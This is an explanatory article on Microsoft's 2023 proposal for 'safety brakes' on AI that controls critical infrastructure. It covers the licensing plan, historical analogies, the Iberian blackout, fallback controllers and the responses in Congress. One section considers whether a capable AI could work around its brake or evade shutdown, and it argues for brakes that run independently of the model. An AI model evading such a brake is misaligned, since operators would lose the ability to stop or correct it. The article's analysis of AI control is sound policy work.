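# Microsoft's "safety brakes" proposal for AI systems that control critical infrastructure

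## What Microsoft proposed in May 2023

On 25 May 2023, Microsoft released *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, a five-point policy paper. In its second point, the company recommends that governments require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, communications, emergency and other services a society depends on. Microsoft uses the term for a built-in means of detecting unintended behaviour in an AI system and disengaging or deactivating it, so that people keep control.

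Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, signed the foreword. He presented the blueprint at an event in Washington the same day, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* He is still the company's president, and in October 2026 he again called for such a brake, according to Constantin's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (2026).

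Microsoft had a large stake in the subject. In January, OpenAI (2023), the developer of ChatGPT, had announced a multi-year, multi-billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, following earlier ones in 2019 and 2021. Microsoft had also built the supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, then its most advanced model, and sold access to that model through its cloud service. On 16 May, nine days before the blueprint came out, OpenAI's chief executive testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for AI models above a threshold of capability. When a senator asked what he would do first, he said he would form a new agency to grant and revoke such licences, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. Microsoft endorsed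 his call.

The blueprint's other four points are to build on existing government safety frameworks for AI, create a body of law that follows the layers of the technology, promote transparency and academic access, and set up public-private partnerships. In *Governing AI*, the recording of his Washington speech, Smith calls the layered law the most substantive part of the paper. It includes the licensing proposal, and one of the four steps in the safety brakes proposal depends on it.

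### The four steps

The government would begin by defining the class of high-risk systems that need a brake. In the United States the Secretary of Homeland Security already identifies critical infrastructure, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of that department, lists 16 sectors of it. But belonging to a sector is not enough. Microsoft wanted the rule to reach only AI that controls the operation of infrastructure, and it left out low-risk uses inside the same companies, giving employee productivity tools and customer service agents as examples. To start the discussion it suggested four criteria. The class would cover systems that

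- make choices or carry out actions that affect large networks;
- handle physical inputs and outputs, such as sensor readings and orders to machines;
- work with full or partial autonomy; and
- carry a "significant potential risk of large-scale harm", be it physical, economic or environmental.

Microsoft joined the four conditions with "and", so a system would presumably have to meet all of them. The last condition largely determines which systems qualify, but it is also the vaguest, since Microsoft put no figure on "significant" or "large-scale".

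Next, the government would require developers to design the brakes in from the start. Microsoft expected the brakes to differ between systems, but every system would have to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate if it showed unintended behaviour. The company also asked for brakes at several levels of the system and for good practice in designing the interface that staff use. Microsoft said "the system" should do the detecting, but it is unclear whether this means that the AI model checks itself or that a separate, simpler program checks the model. The difference matters because a fault in the model could also disable the model's own checks.

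The third duty falls on operators, the organisations that run AI in their own infrastructure. They would have to test and monitor it, and the government would have to make sure they did. The testing has to fit the planned use, because a developer's general assessment of an advanced model does not show how that model will behave once a utility connects it to a particular water system. Operators would test each component as well as the whole system, and Microsoft expected them to work closely with their regulators and with whoever runs the datacenter. Microsoft also wrote that it should be "provable" that humans can remain in control at all times. This is a demanding standard, because a test shows only that a brake worked when someone tried it, and the blueprint contains no method for proving more than that.

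Finally, AI systems that control designated critical infrastructure could run only in datacenters licensed by a government for that purpose. To get a licence, a datacenter would need its own way to stop the systems it hosts if the brake in the application fails, which Microsoft called "a second and separate layer of protection". The datacenter would not have to belong to a large cloud company, so a power or water company could build its own and qualify for a licence. The scope of this step is slightly unclear, because the heading covers "designated critical infrastructure" while the paragraph under it refers to "higher-risk" infrastructure systems. A regulator would have to decide whether every system with a built-in brake must also run in a licensed datacenter.

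### A hypothetical case: balancing a regional grid

In his Washington speech, Smith used a power company as his example but gave it only one sentence. The hypothetical case below fills in the details.

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Suppose a regional utility uses an AI system to keep them matched. The system reads thousands of sensors, forecasts demand, and sends orders to power plants and large batteries every few seconds. Control room staff watch it but do not approve each order. This system meets all four criteria: the grid is a large network, the sensor readings and orders are physical inputs and outputs, the system is at least semi-autonomous, and a bad enough mistake could black out the region.

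On a hot evening, a faulty forecast could lead the system to order plants to cut their output while demand is still rising. The developer's built-in brake would have to detect the error, perhaps by comparing the orders with the grid's measured frequency, which drops when supply falls short of demand, and then disengage the AI. The staff would also need their own control, since Smith wanted the power company to be able to slow the model down or turn it off. Slowing it down might mean limiting how much it can change any one plant's output in a minute.

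The utility would have rehearsed all of this beforehand with its own staff on a simulation of its own grid, and it would repeat the exercise regularly. If the brake failed anyway, say because the program that carries the stop command had crashed, the datacenter's operator could halt the AI by stopping its computation directly. This second brake is presumably cruder, because people in a datacenter are unlikely to know what the grid is doing at that moment or whether stopping the AI will help. Microsoft asked for a separate layer of protection but didn't ask for it to have a separate owner, so if the utility holds the licence for its own datacenter, it controls both brakes.

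The same utility might also run a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their bills, possibly on the same underlying model. The chatbot sends no orders to any plant, and a wrong answer wastes some of a customer's time or money, so it would need no brake and no licensed datacenter. The duty therefore depends on how a model is used much more than on which model it is. That seems right, because the danger comes from what the software can switch on and off. A chatbot that can disconnect and reconnect homes is a harder case. It deals with one household at a time, but a single fault repeated across a million accounts would be a large-scale harm, and the four criteria do not settle whether the chatbot belongs in the class.

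### The licensing plan around the brakes

The safety brakes were one part of a larger proposal, in which Microsoft divided AI into three layers and suggested different rules for each. The top layer is applications, the programs people use. Microsoft thought existing law would mostly be enough for these. For example, a bank may not discriminate in its mortgage lending, whether or not a machine makes the decision. The middle layer is the models, and the small number of "highly capable" ones would need a licence from a new regulator. The bottom layer is the datacenters, and those that test or run such models would also need a licence.

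A developer seeking a model licence might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have it tested extensively by internal and outside experts. Monitoring would continue after release. Microsoft suggested deciding which models need a licence by the computing power used in training, which it admitted was an imperfect measure, and soon moving to a test of what the model can do. A datacenter would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and possibly for compliance with export controls. Once licensed, its operator would have a continuing duty to protect the models from attack, know who the customers are in sensitive cases, help enforce export controls, and ensure that AI running critical infrastructure has working safety brakes.

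This was a bigger role for government than some of Microsoft's competitors wanted. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, a same-day report for Fortune, pointed out that Google had just published a policy paper that relied on existing regulators and did not ask for a new agency. Kahn also mentioned the fear of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Smith seems to have expected this concern. He told his audience that Microsoft fits in "at every layer", then said it would be a huge mistake to think the plan was only about big companies, since any company can build and run its own datacenter and many infrastructure providers already do.

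Microsoft presented the brakes and the licences together, but a legislature could enact the first three steps without licensing anyone, through the agencies that already oversee power or water. Only the fourth step needs a body that licenses datacenters. Without that step, the utility in the example would still have a brake in its application and a duty to test it, but no guaranteed second way to stop the system.

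### Who builds the brake

The blueprint is inconsistent about who must build the safety brakes. In the foreword, new laws "would require operators of these systems to build safety brakes" into them. In the detailed section, developers must build the brakes, and operators test and monitor. Readers who saw only the foreword or press coverage may well have come away with the first version, which Treasury & Risk's *Microsoft calls for a new U.S. agency to regulate AI* (2023) quoted. Microsoft appears to have settled on the second. The August 2023 edition of its *Governing AI* for India repeats the four steps almost word for word, with developers building the brakes, and its foreword no longer contains the sentence about operators.

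The difference matters a good deal to a utility that buys its AI from a supplier, because the utility can test a brake and train its staff to use it but may have no access to the product's internals and no way to add a brake itself. If the law put the duty on operators alone, they would have to pass it on to their suppliers by contract. Putting the duty on developers still leaves some doubt about who is responsible, because several companies may have built the system. For example, a software firm might write the grid application and use OpenAI's model over the internet. Microsoft wrote "system developers", and its description of the datacenter's brake as a backup for "application-level measures" suggests that it meant the software firm. A utility that writes its own application would then be both developer and operator, which may explain the foreword's wording.

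In September, Smith (2023) divided responsibility more clearly between developers and operators. *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony for a Senate subcommittee, went through the same four steps. Developers build the brakes into the design. "Deployers", the testimony's word for operators, must periodically test and validate the system, and they are accountable for proving that they can operate the brakes and that the system stays under human control. In May, Microsoft had said only that control should be provable, without specifying who had to prove it.

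The testimony also changed which systems the proposal covered. Smith kept the four criteria but applied them, at least initially, to "highly capable AI systems". The blueprint had listed high capability as one of several things to look out for, alongside growing autonomy and a connection to the physical world. Read strictly, the new wording excludes a modest, purpose-built grid controller, even if it could black out a region as thoroughly as an advanced model could. Smith also told the senators that relatively few AI systems yet had the kind of control that would call for a brake, but argued that this did not justify delay.

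### What Microsoft left open

Microsoft said that every part of the blueprint needed deeper development, which is reasonable for a policy paper. A regulator could fill in some of the missing details later, but whether a brake would do any good depends on how other gaps are filled.

Microsoft wrote that the right people should be able to use the brake "quickly" but gave no figure. Trouble on a power grid can spread within seconds, while badly timed traffic lights may take much longer to do serious harm. If the brake has to act within a second, a person can't trigger it, so human control has to take another form, such as people setting in advance the limits at which the system shuts off automatically.

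Microsoft also did not say whether the utility or the datacenter makes the final decision to stop the AI, or whether a regulator could order a stop. The utility and the datacenter each have a brake, and their staff may disagree about when to use it. The datacenter's staff might see behaviour that alarms them while the utility's control room believes the AI is coping well with a storm. Stopping the AI wrongly could itself cause a blackout.

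The most serious gap is that the four steps deal with stopping the AI but not with what replaces it. The foreword describes the brakes as "fail-safe systems", and Kahn understandably took them to be a way for infrastructure to revert quickly to human control, but the steps don't go that far. A grid still needs balancing after its AI shuts down. That takes either a simpler automatic controller on standby or enough people who can still do the job by hand after months or years of watching a machine do it, and Microsoft required neither. The proposal's mandatory tests might reveal the problem if they continued after the AI stopped.

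The plan also sets no penalties. Microsoft proposed enforcing the licensing scheme at datacenters, so a datacenter operator that failed in its duties could presumably lose its licence. A utility that skipped its tests would have no such licence unless it ran its own datacenter.

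## The comparison with elevator brakes and circuit breakers

Microsoft defended its proposal mostly with history. It began with the printing press, which Europe embraced in the late 1400s and the Ottoman Empire mostly banned, and it linked Dutch enthusiasm for books to the country's later economic success. Microsoft concluded that governments do better to control a useful invention than to reject it. It then listed technologies that people came to trust once they were fitted with a brake or a similar safeguard: elevators, electrical wiring, school buses and airliners. In his Senate testimony, Smith put more emphasis on the law, arguing that where a failure could do widespread harm, it is often right to make suppliers install a backup safety system and to ensure that people can use it.

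Microsoft makes a historical claim, that brakes and the laws requiring them made dangerous machines acceptable, and an engineering claim, that AI can have a brake in roughly the way an elevator does. The historical claim is partly right but oversimplified. The engineering claim is more doubtful, because Microsoft's examples work in quite different ways and some are poor models for a power grid.

### Otis and the building codes

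According to Microsoft, the public thought elevators too dangerous until 1854, when Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own elevator above a crowd in New York and the brake caught the car. In Elevator World's *Elisha Otis’ “Improved Elevator”*, the architectural historian Lee Gray checked the story against newspapers and journals of the time. A New York Tribune report from 30 May 1854 confirms the central scene, describing how Otis rode up and down on the platform and occasionally cut the rope.

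Toothed racks ran up the wooden guides on either side of the elevator platform, and the tension of the rope held a set of pads clear of the teeth. If the rope broke, a stiff spring pushed the pads into the teeth and stopped the platform, without anyone having to notice the break or decide what to do.

Smith was wrong to tell the senators that Otis invented the elevator. An English mill built in 1803-04 already had a belt-driven lift for goods and workers, according to Gray's *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935*. Otis's brake wasn't wholly new either. Gray's *Elisha Otis at Crystal Palace, Part 2*, in Elevator World, describes a British mining device of 1807 that worked in much the same way, and which the US Patent Office cited when it first rejected Otis's application in 1860. Otis did build a business on his brake, selling 118 elevators in 11 states by the end of 1859, but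 Gray concludes that the demonstration was not the turning point of popular legend.

The brake did not always work either. In February 1861, a newly installed rope on an Otis elevator in a New York factory came loose because nobody had fastened it properly. The loaded platform was starting down from the fifth floor, and the brake did not catch until the second floor. The impact killed one employee and injured another man, Nazaire Struelens. Gray quotes Otis's explanation that the frame had bent and blocked the spring, and his remark that he had "never warranted elevators to be perfectly safe", since their safety depended partly on how operators treated them. A month later, Struelens died after falling down the unguarded shaft, an accident that no brake on the platform could have prevented.

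In 1865 Otis's son Charles patented a brake triggered by the car's speed, for accidents in which a falling car failed to set off the original device, which relied on the tension in the rope. Finding this better trigger took about a decade. An AI brake would have to detect "unintended behaviour", which is far harder to define than speed or rope tension.

Smith also testified that "it wasn't long" before city building codes required brakes on all elevators. But *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, dates the first elevator regulations in major US cities to between 1911 and 1914, at least 57 years after Otis's demonstration. The society's own national model code followed in 1921. Massachusetts moved sooner, but its law still came 28 years after the demonstration, in 1882. It required a mechanical device to hold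 the car, as the court put it in *Murphy v. Webster*. In *Bourgo v. White*, the judges ruled that the device had to be suitable and approved by the state, but did not have to hold the car under all circumstances. Microsoft's standard for AI, "provable" human control at all times, is much stricter.

People used elevators before the law regulated them and before they were very safe. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics* cites a pamphlet on 401 fatal accidents in Chicago and its county between December 1904 and March 1916. Researchers at the US Bureau of Standards, working from newspaper clippings, counted 971 deaths nationwide in five and a half years from 1913. These totals don't show how many people a compulsory brake would have saved, since some victims, like Struelens, fell down open shafts. But they weaken the claim that public acceptance depended on brakes and laws.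 They arguably strengthen Smith's practical conclusion, because they show how many people can die when a useful machine spreads for decades before it is regulated.

### How the devices differ

Smith's four examples all make a machine safer, but they differ in what triggers them, whether the machine can stay stopped without causing harm, and whether it could work against them.

| Device | What triggers it | Is stopping safe? | Could the controlled thing work against it? |
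|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator brake | A spring or speed governor, with no human decision | Usually: the car stays still in its shaft | No |
| Circuit breaker | Current above a set limit, with no human decision | Usually, unless something vital loses power | No |
| School bus emergency brake | The driver | Usually, though less so on a railway crossing | No |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | A machine warns and the pilot acts | No: the aircraft has to keep flying | No |
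| Microsoft's AI brake | The system, its staff or the datacenter | Only if something else can take over | Perhaps, if the AI is capable enough |

The circuit breaker fits badly with Microsoft's emphasis on human control. People set its limit beforehand and reset it afterwards, but it has to trip without them, because a short circuit can start a fire before anyone reaches a switch. Yet Microsoft wanted brakes so that AI would "remain under human control", and it praised aircraft safety systems for leaving critical decisions to pilots. A regulator would write a very different rule depending on whether the model was the breaker, which acts automatically, or the aircraft, where a person decides.

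The later history of elevators suggests a way to choose between them. New York's 1911 code limited elevators to 700 feet per minute, which ASME says was based on what a human operator could handle. The architects of the Empire State Building wanted speeds of up to 1,200. City officials and engineers came to accept higher speeds because the new elevators used automatic controls, rather than an operator's reflexes, to stop at the right floor. Otis installed the faster elevators but agreed to run them at 700 until the city changed its code. A similar rule for AI would let a system act only as fast as its human supervisors can follow until an automatic safeguard had passed its tests. Microsoft didn't propose this, though it did want people to be able to slow a system down.

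Stopping is also safer for some kinds of infrastructure than for others. Traffic lights can switch to flashing red, which slows and annoys drivers but is tolerable. A water utility may have hours of supply in its tanks. A power grid is more like an aircraft in flight, because it has to keep running while someone deals with the fault.

### The Iberian blackout as a test

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how stopping can make things worse. AI played no part in the official explanation, but many automatic brakes did, in the form of protective switches that disconnect power plants from the grid when the voltage gets too high, much as a circuit breaker disconnects a house when the current gets too high. Each switch protects its own plant's equipment, and disconnection is a safe state for that plant.

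For the grid it was not. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on their findings, gives the sequence to the second. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada. At 12:33:16 it lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and a second later 928 more across five provinces. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe's grid, and by 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

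The failure spread because the plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and pushed other plants past their limits. Some switches also acted too early. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found plants whose thresholds were below the levels in the rules, and others that disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. More than 50 million people lost power, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the first event of its kind.

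Human control did no better. Spanish operators had shunt reactors, large coils that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they switched these by hand. ENTSO-E reports that about 58% of the capacity was in use at 12:32 and that there was no time to connect the rest. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors only minutes earlier, when oscillations had pulled the voltage down. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), points out that the standard measures they took against the oscillations also made the high voltage worse.

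The grid also had a last resort, an automatic scheme that disconnects some customers to save the rest of the system. It worked as designed but still failed, because its designers had planned for a shortage of generation and the problem was excess voltage.

The panel still recommended automatic control of the shunt reactors, along with checks that every plant's protective settings suit the grid as a whole, so its findings don't imply that grids need less automation. An AI controller also differs from a power plant, because the grid loses a plant's electricity when the plant disconnects, whereas equipment directed by an AI can keep running after the AI disengages if something else controls it.

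Still, the blackout counts against a simple rule that any system must disengage whenever it detects trouble. If a hundred plants used the same AI product with the same threshold, one disturbance could make all their systems disengage in the same second, when the grid is least able to handle it. Microsoft asked operators to test each system and its components, but no single utility can test what happens when all the utilities' brakes act together. A grid operator or regulator would have to run that test, and would need the power to change the settings.

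### What a workable brake needs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state, but on a power grid, someone has to design that state in advance. It mainly requires a fallback controller, a simpler system that takes over when the AI disengages.

Google had a safety brake of this kind in 2018. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had first built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's datacenters, but staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the next version controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains how it worked. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that met its safety constraints. The datacenter's local control system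 then checked the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI violated a constraint, the system moved automatically to a neutral state. Staff could also leave AI mode at any time, and control would pass smoothly to the ordinary rules that most of the industry used.

This is much closer to a workable design than a brake alone. It was possible partly because conventional rules for running a cooling plant already existed. A plant designed around AI from the start might have no such rules to fall back on, unless someone paid to write and maintain them. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, for the sake of safety, and energy savings still averaged around 30%. The narrow range probably makes the handover easier too, since simple rules can take over only in conditions they can handle.

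Cooling leaves more time to correct mistakes than a power grid does, though, because buildings warm up slowly. The Iberian grid went from the first major disconnection to the loss of its last link with France in 27 seconds, less than a tenth of the interval between the cooling system's decisions. Gamble and Gao were also describing their own system, and they gave no figures for how often anyone used the fallback. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reported smaller savings of about 9% and 13% in later trials at two commercial sites, and listed keeping the AI within its constraints among the challenges.

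A fallback controller will sometimes meet conditions it can't handle either, and then people have to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice that keeps operators skilled, yet they have to take control when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

Later research suggests that some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with mental work such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Running a grid from a control room is nearly all mental work, so grid operators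 may be more prone to this problem than pilots.

The remedy is for staff to practise running the plant without the AI, and testing the brake gives them little of that practice. They can show every month that the AI disengages on command without ever running the plant themselves. After the Iberian blackout, several attempts to restart Spanish regions from their own power plants failed, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. The panel recommended joint restoration exercises at least every three years, according to Power Magazine. The equivalent for AI would be to switch the system off on a schedule and have the operators and the fallback controller run the plant, though it would run somewhat less efficiently each time.

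### Whether an AI could override its brake

An elevator can't learn that it has a brake, but Microsoft acknowledged that an AI system more capable than people might work around its brakes or anticipate how people would respond at every step. In reply, it said that outside experts from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. The experts had concluded that neither model was capable enough to do those things.

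That was a reasonable answer about the models of early 2023, but the objection was about future ones. Microsoft partly conceded this, called for continued research and an industry-wide commitment to such testing, and used the point to argue for special rules for the most capable models. Developers have since replaced both of the tested models with far more capable ones, so the 2023 tests no longer settle the question.

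Otis's spring worked independently of the hoisting machinery, which suggests part of an answer. An AI brake should likewise work independently of the model, using separate equipment that is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly and has limits the model has no authority to change. DeepMind's local control system was a step in this direction, and the second brake that Microsoft wanted in the datacenter would be another. Separation also helps against ordinary faults, so it is worth having even if the worry about override is exaggerated.

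The objection is much weaker for a purpose-built controller that only forecasts demand and adjusts output, because such software has no general ability to reason about the people supervising it. But under the narrower scope in Smith's testimony, the law would require brakes on the systems where they are least certain to work and leave them optional on simpler controllers, where they would probably work.

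## How senators and critics responded in 2023 and 2024

Smith's September testimony was partly a response to a plan that two senators had published a few days earlier. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal's office released their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a short outline for a future law. The senators wanted licences for AI developers under an independent oversight body, legal liability for harm, export controls, transparency rules, and protections for consumers and children.

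### Two meanings of "safety brakes"

The phrase "safety brakes" appears once in the framework, under consumer protection. Companies that use AI in "high-risk or consequential situations" would have to adopt "safety brakes, including giving notice when A.I. is being used to make decisions", and people would have a right to human review. The framework does not mention power, water or any other critical infrastructure.

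Smith nevertheless wrote in his testimony that the framework "recognizes this critical role for 'safety brakes'", but he and the senators meant different things by the phrase. He immediately went on to discuss AI models that control power grids and traffic.

Under the senators' rule, a bank whose AI turns down a mortgage application must tell the applicant that it used AI, and she can ask a person to review the decision. The AI keeps running. Microsoft's brake would not help her, because a mortgage program handles no physical inputs or outputs and so falls outside the company's four criteria. The program may also be working exactly as its developer intended. The senators' rule would be little use on a power grid, because residents gain little from learning that AI was balancing the grid during a blackout, and a human review would come too late to prevent it.

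Smith's reading has some basis, because the word "including" allows for other kinds of brake and running a power grid is surely a high-risk situation. Congress could have added Microsoft's version when it turned the outline into a bill, although the senators had not yet asked for it.

The senators' licensing plan also differed from Microsoft's. It would have required licences for developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, but it did not mention licensing datacenters, where Microsoft wanted its second brake. Unlike Microsoft's proposal, it would have let the oversight body penalise AI companies whose systems caused harm, and let victims sue them. If a court counted a blackout as such a harm, a supplier of grid software would have a financial reason to build a good brake, even if no rule specified one.

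### The hearing of 12 September 2023

Seven senators attended the hearing, which lasted a little over two and a quarter hours. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Smith's spoken case for brakes took less than a minute or so. He asked the senators to "keep AI under the control of people" and said that any company wanting AI to control the electrical grid, the water supply or all the self-driving cars on the road would need a safety brake, just as every home has a circuit breaker. (Whoever transcribed this wrote "safety breaks".)

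He wanted brakes especially for "any AI application or system that controls critical infrastructure". This wording is broader than his written testimony of the same day, because it plainly also includes simple grid controllers.

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested stricter human control. He wanted a person between an AI's output and any grievous harm it could cause, and he thought this would keep AI from shutting down the power grid. Under Dally's rule, a person has to approve what the AI proposes before it happens, while Smith's lets the AI act unless a person stops it. Dally's rule is safer when there is time to think, but if a grid controller sends orders every few seconds, the person will either delay urgent orders or approve them unread. Dally doesn't seem to have meant the rule strictly. Nobody approves each turn a driverless car makes, and in the same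 answer he pointed out that people already use autonomous vehicles.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, said that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails "fail to ask questions about whether particular AI systems should exist at all". He wanted outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. None of his examples involved infrastructure, but the argument also applies to Microsoft's proposal. The proposal's first step divides systems into those that need a brake and those that don't, with no category for a system that nobody should install, such as a grid controller with no workable fallback.

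Smith agreed with Hartzog that this was no time for half measures, though he didn't take up the bans. His answer to Blumenthal's first question partly meets the objection. He said the highest-risk applications, as well as the most advanced models, should need a government licence before release. A regulator could then refuse to license a grid controller it considered too dangerous. Microsoft's blueprint had mostly left applications to existing law.

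Hartzog also warned that companies turn audits and certifications into box-checking, which could easily happen to routine tests of a brake. But he urged lawmakers to regulate how AI systems are designed, and requiring a brake would do that.

The senators showed little interest in safety brakes. None of their questions mentioned them or critical infrastructure, and the power grid came up only when Smith or Dally raised it. Hawley pressed Smith on why children of 13 could use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and later on the company's staff and research centres in China. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election advertisements, and Mazie Hirono about disinformation after the Maui fire. John Kennedy wanted people to have the right to know when a "robot" had produced what they were reading or watching, and who owned the robot. His proposal is close to the notice requirement in the framework, so the senators'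 questions fit their own meaning of "safety brakes" better than Microsoft's.

Jon Ossoff came closest to the subject when he asked, in the second half of the hearing, what a law would regulate. Smith listed models, applications and datacenters, and said there should be safety systems "at one, two, or all three levels" if AI was going to control something like the power grid. This was looser than the blueprint, which proposed one brake in the application and another in the datacenter.

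Ossoff then asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models at the time or every model above some threshold. Smith admitted the question was hard. He imagined an academic's small open-source model (one that anyone can download and modify) that did only four things well but could help someone create a dangerous virus. A rule aimed at the largest models would not cover that model or a simple grid controller.

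Ossoff also asked who would hold the licence. Smith replied that it would mostly be the developer, just as Boeing needs government certification for a new aircraft before United Airlines can fly it. A utility that bought a licensed model would presumably not need its own model licence, but Microsoft's fourth step would still require it to run the system in a licensed datacenter.

Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Kennedy thought Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and expected "baby steps".

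### Gralla's objection to the brakes

Outside the Senate, critics mostly attacked the licences. Preston Gralla, a Computerworld columnist, did criticise the brakes, but only because he thought them too obvious to matter much. In *Microsoft pushes for government regulation of AI. Should we trust it?*, Gralla (2023) called them "the lowest of low-hanging fruit" and the only specific recommendation in the blueprint. In his view, the rest amounted to doing nothing while sounding important. He suspected that OpenAI's Altman, with Microsoft's backing, was steering Congress towards dramatic but distant dangers and away from present ones such as misinformation, job losses and growing monopolies.

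Some of this criticism is unfair. The licensing plan was specific enough to alarm many people, and AI that runs a water system is not a distant, apocalyptic worry. Gralla himself approved of the European Union's draft AI law, which covered systems that operate water and energy supplies.

His main complaint is stronger. Microsoft risked little by opposing a grid controller that nobody can switch off, because hardly anyone would defend one and few AI systems needed a brake at the time. It also left the harder details open. But the company did accept one potentially expensive duty, because as the owner of many datacenters it would have to provide the second brake for infrastructure customers.

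Still, an obvious safety measure can be worth requiring, as the long wait for elevator laws suggests. Gralla's criticism is a reason to ask for a more detailed rule, not to oppose the brakes.

### Licensing and regulatory capture

Microsoft's plan to license models and datacenters met much more resistance. In June 2023, Smith discussed it with reporters in Europe, including Fortune's Jeremy Kahn. Kahn (2023), in *The atom bomb or the airliner?*, put the main criticism to him, a charge of regulatory capture: start-ups and open-source developers, unlike large companies, could not afford to comply with strict licensing and customer-checking rules, so the rules would protect Microsoft from competition.

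Smith replied that needing a licence to drive hasn't stopped millions of people from getting one, so open-source developers could get licences too. He added that governments, not companies, write the rules, and he hoped they would find a way to serve more than one goal at once.

The driving comparison is weak because a driving test is cheap and examines one person, whereas Microsoft wanted internal and outside experts to test each highly capable model extensively. That is much closer to certifying an aircraft, the comparison Smith preferred when he talked about international rules. Kahn pointed out that almost every country has agreed to common aviation standards, but that only a handful of companies can compete in selling airliners, partly because the standards are so hard to meet. Having governments write the rules doesn't help much, because the worry is that they will write the ones large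 companies ask for.

After the September hearing, a reporter for GeekWire raised the problem again, and Smith was more direct. He said a licensing regime open in effect to only a few companies "would be a huge step backwards". He wanted licences only for the most powerful and consequential uses, and didn't want them to slow innovation. He told Ossoff much the same. These answers show that he took the problem seriously, but he offered no way of keeping the cost down, such as lower fees or free testing for small developers.

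The senators had proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff to guard against regulatory capture. Such rules might stop an official from favouring a future employer, but they would not help a small company that can't afford the test an honest regulator requires.

Some of the opposition came from large companies. IBM warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). Stability AI, which released open models, was hesitant about licences and said it could not know exactly how the wider community would use its work. Axios also reported a fear that licensing would hurt open-source models first, because a licence probably requires someone to control the model and often nobody does.

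That difficulty largely disappears if the law requires brakes but not model licences. A utility knows what it has connected to its grid, even though Stability AI may not know where its models end up. A small software firm could build a grid application on an open-source model, add a brake, and take responsibility for the result. It would find engineering and testing harder to pay for than Microsoft would, but it would not need a licensing agency's permission to use the model. Requiring a licensed datacenter would bring back some of the difficulty, especially if only large cloud companies found the licence worth getting.

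### Standards without licences

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, wanted to keep the regulator but drop the licences. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he drew on his experience running an agency that oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. He wrote that the government had expected broadcasters to serve the public in return for their licences, but the industry got those expectations weakened or removed. He also argued that licence holders had turned their protected position into economic and then political power.

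He also doubted that licences would cover enough of the technology. During his time at the FCC, the agency shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. He expected "pirate AI" to be even easier to set up, because anyone could download a capable open-source model for free.

Wheeler proposed a new federal agency that would set and enforce standards for AI providers of all sizes, based on what a product does rather than how it is built. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the FCC's limits on interference because it gave off a weak radio signal. Such a standard for a power grid might require voltage and frequency to stay within set limits after the AI disengages. The builder could choose how to meet the standard but would have to provide a fallback, which Microsoft's four steps did not require.

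The radio comparison is flawed, as Wheeler partly acknowledged, because AI models aren't scarce like frequencies. Two stations can't share a frequency in the same place, so licensing one means refusing another, but a government could license every AI developer that passed the test. Wheeler's alternative is also closer to Smith's position than it sounds, since Elmo carried an FCC certification seal and Smith had described licensing to Ossoff as a kind of safety certification. They differ mostly on who has to comply, since Smith wanted to concentrate on the riskiest models and uses, while Wheeler wanted standards for everyone. Microsoft, Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which states that donations don't influence its authors' findings, and Wheeler was arguing against something Microsoft wanted.

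### Surveillance and enforcement

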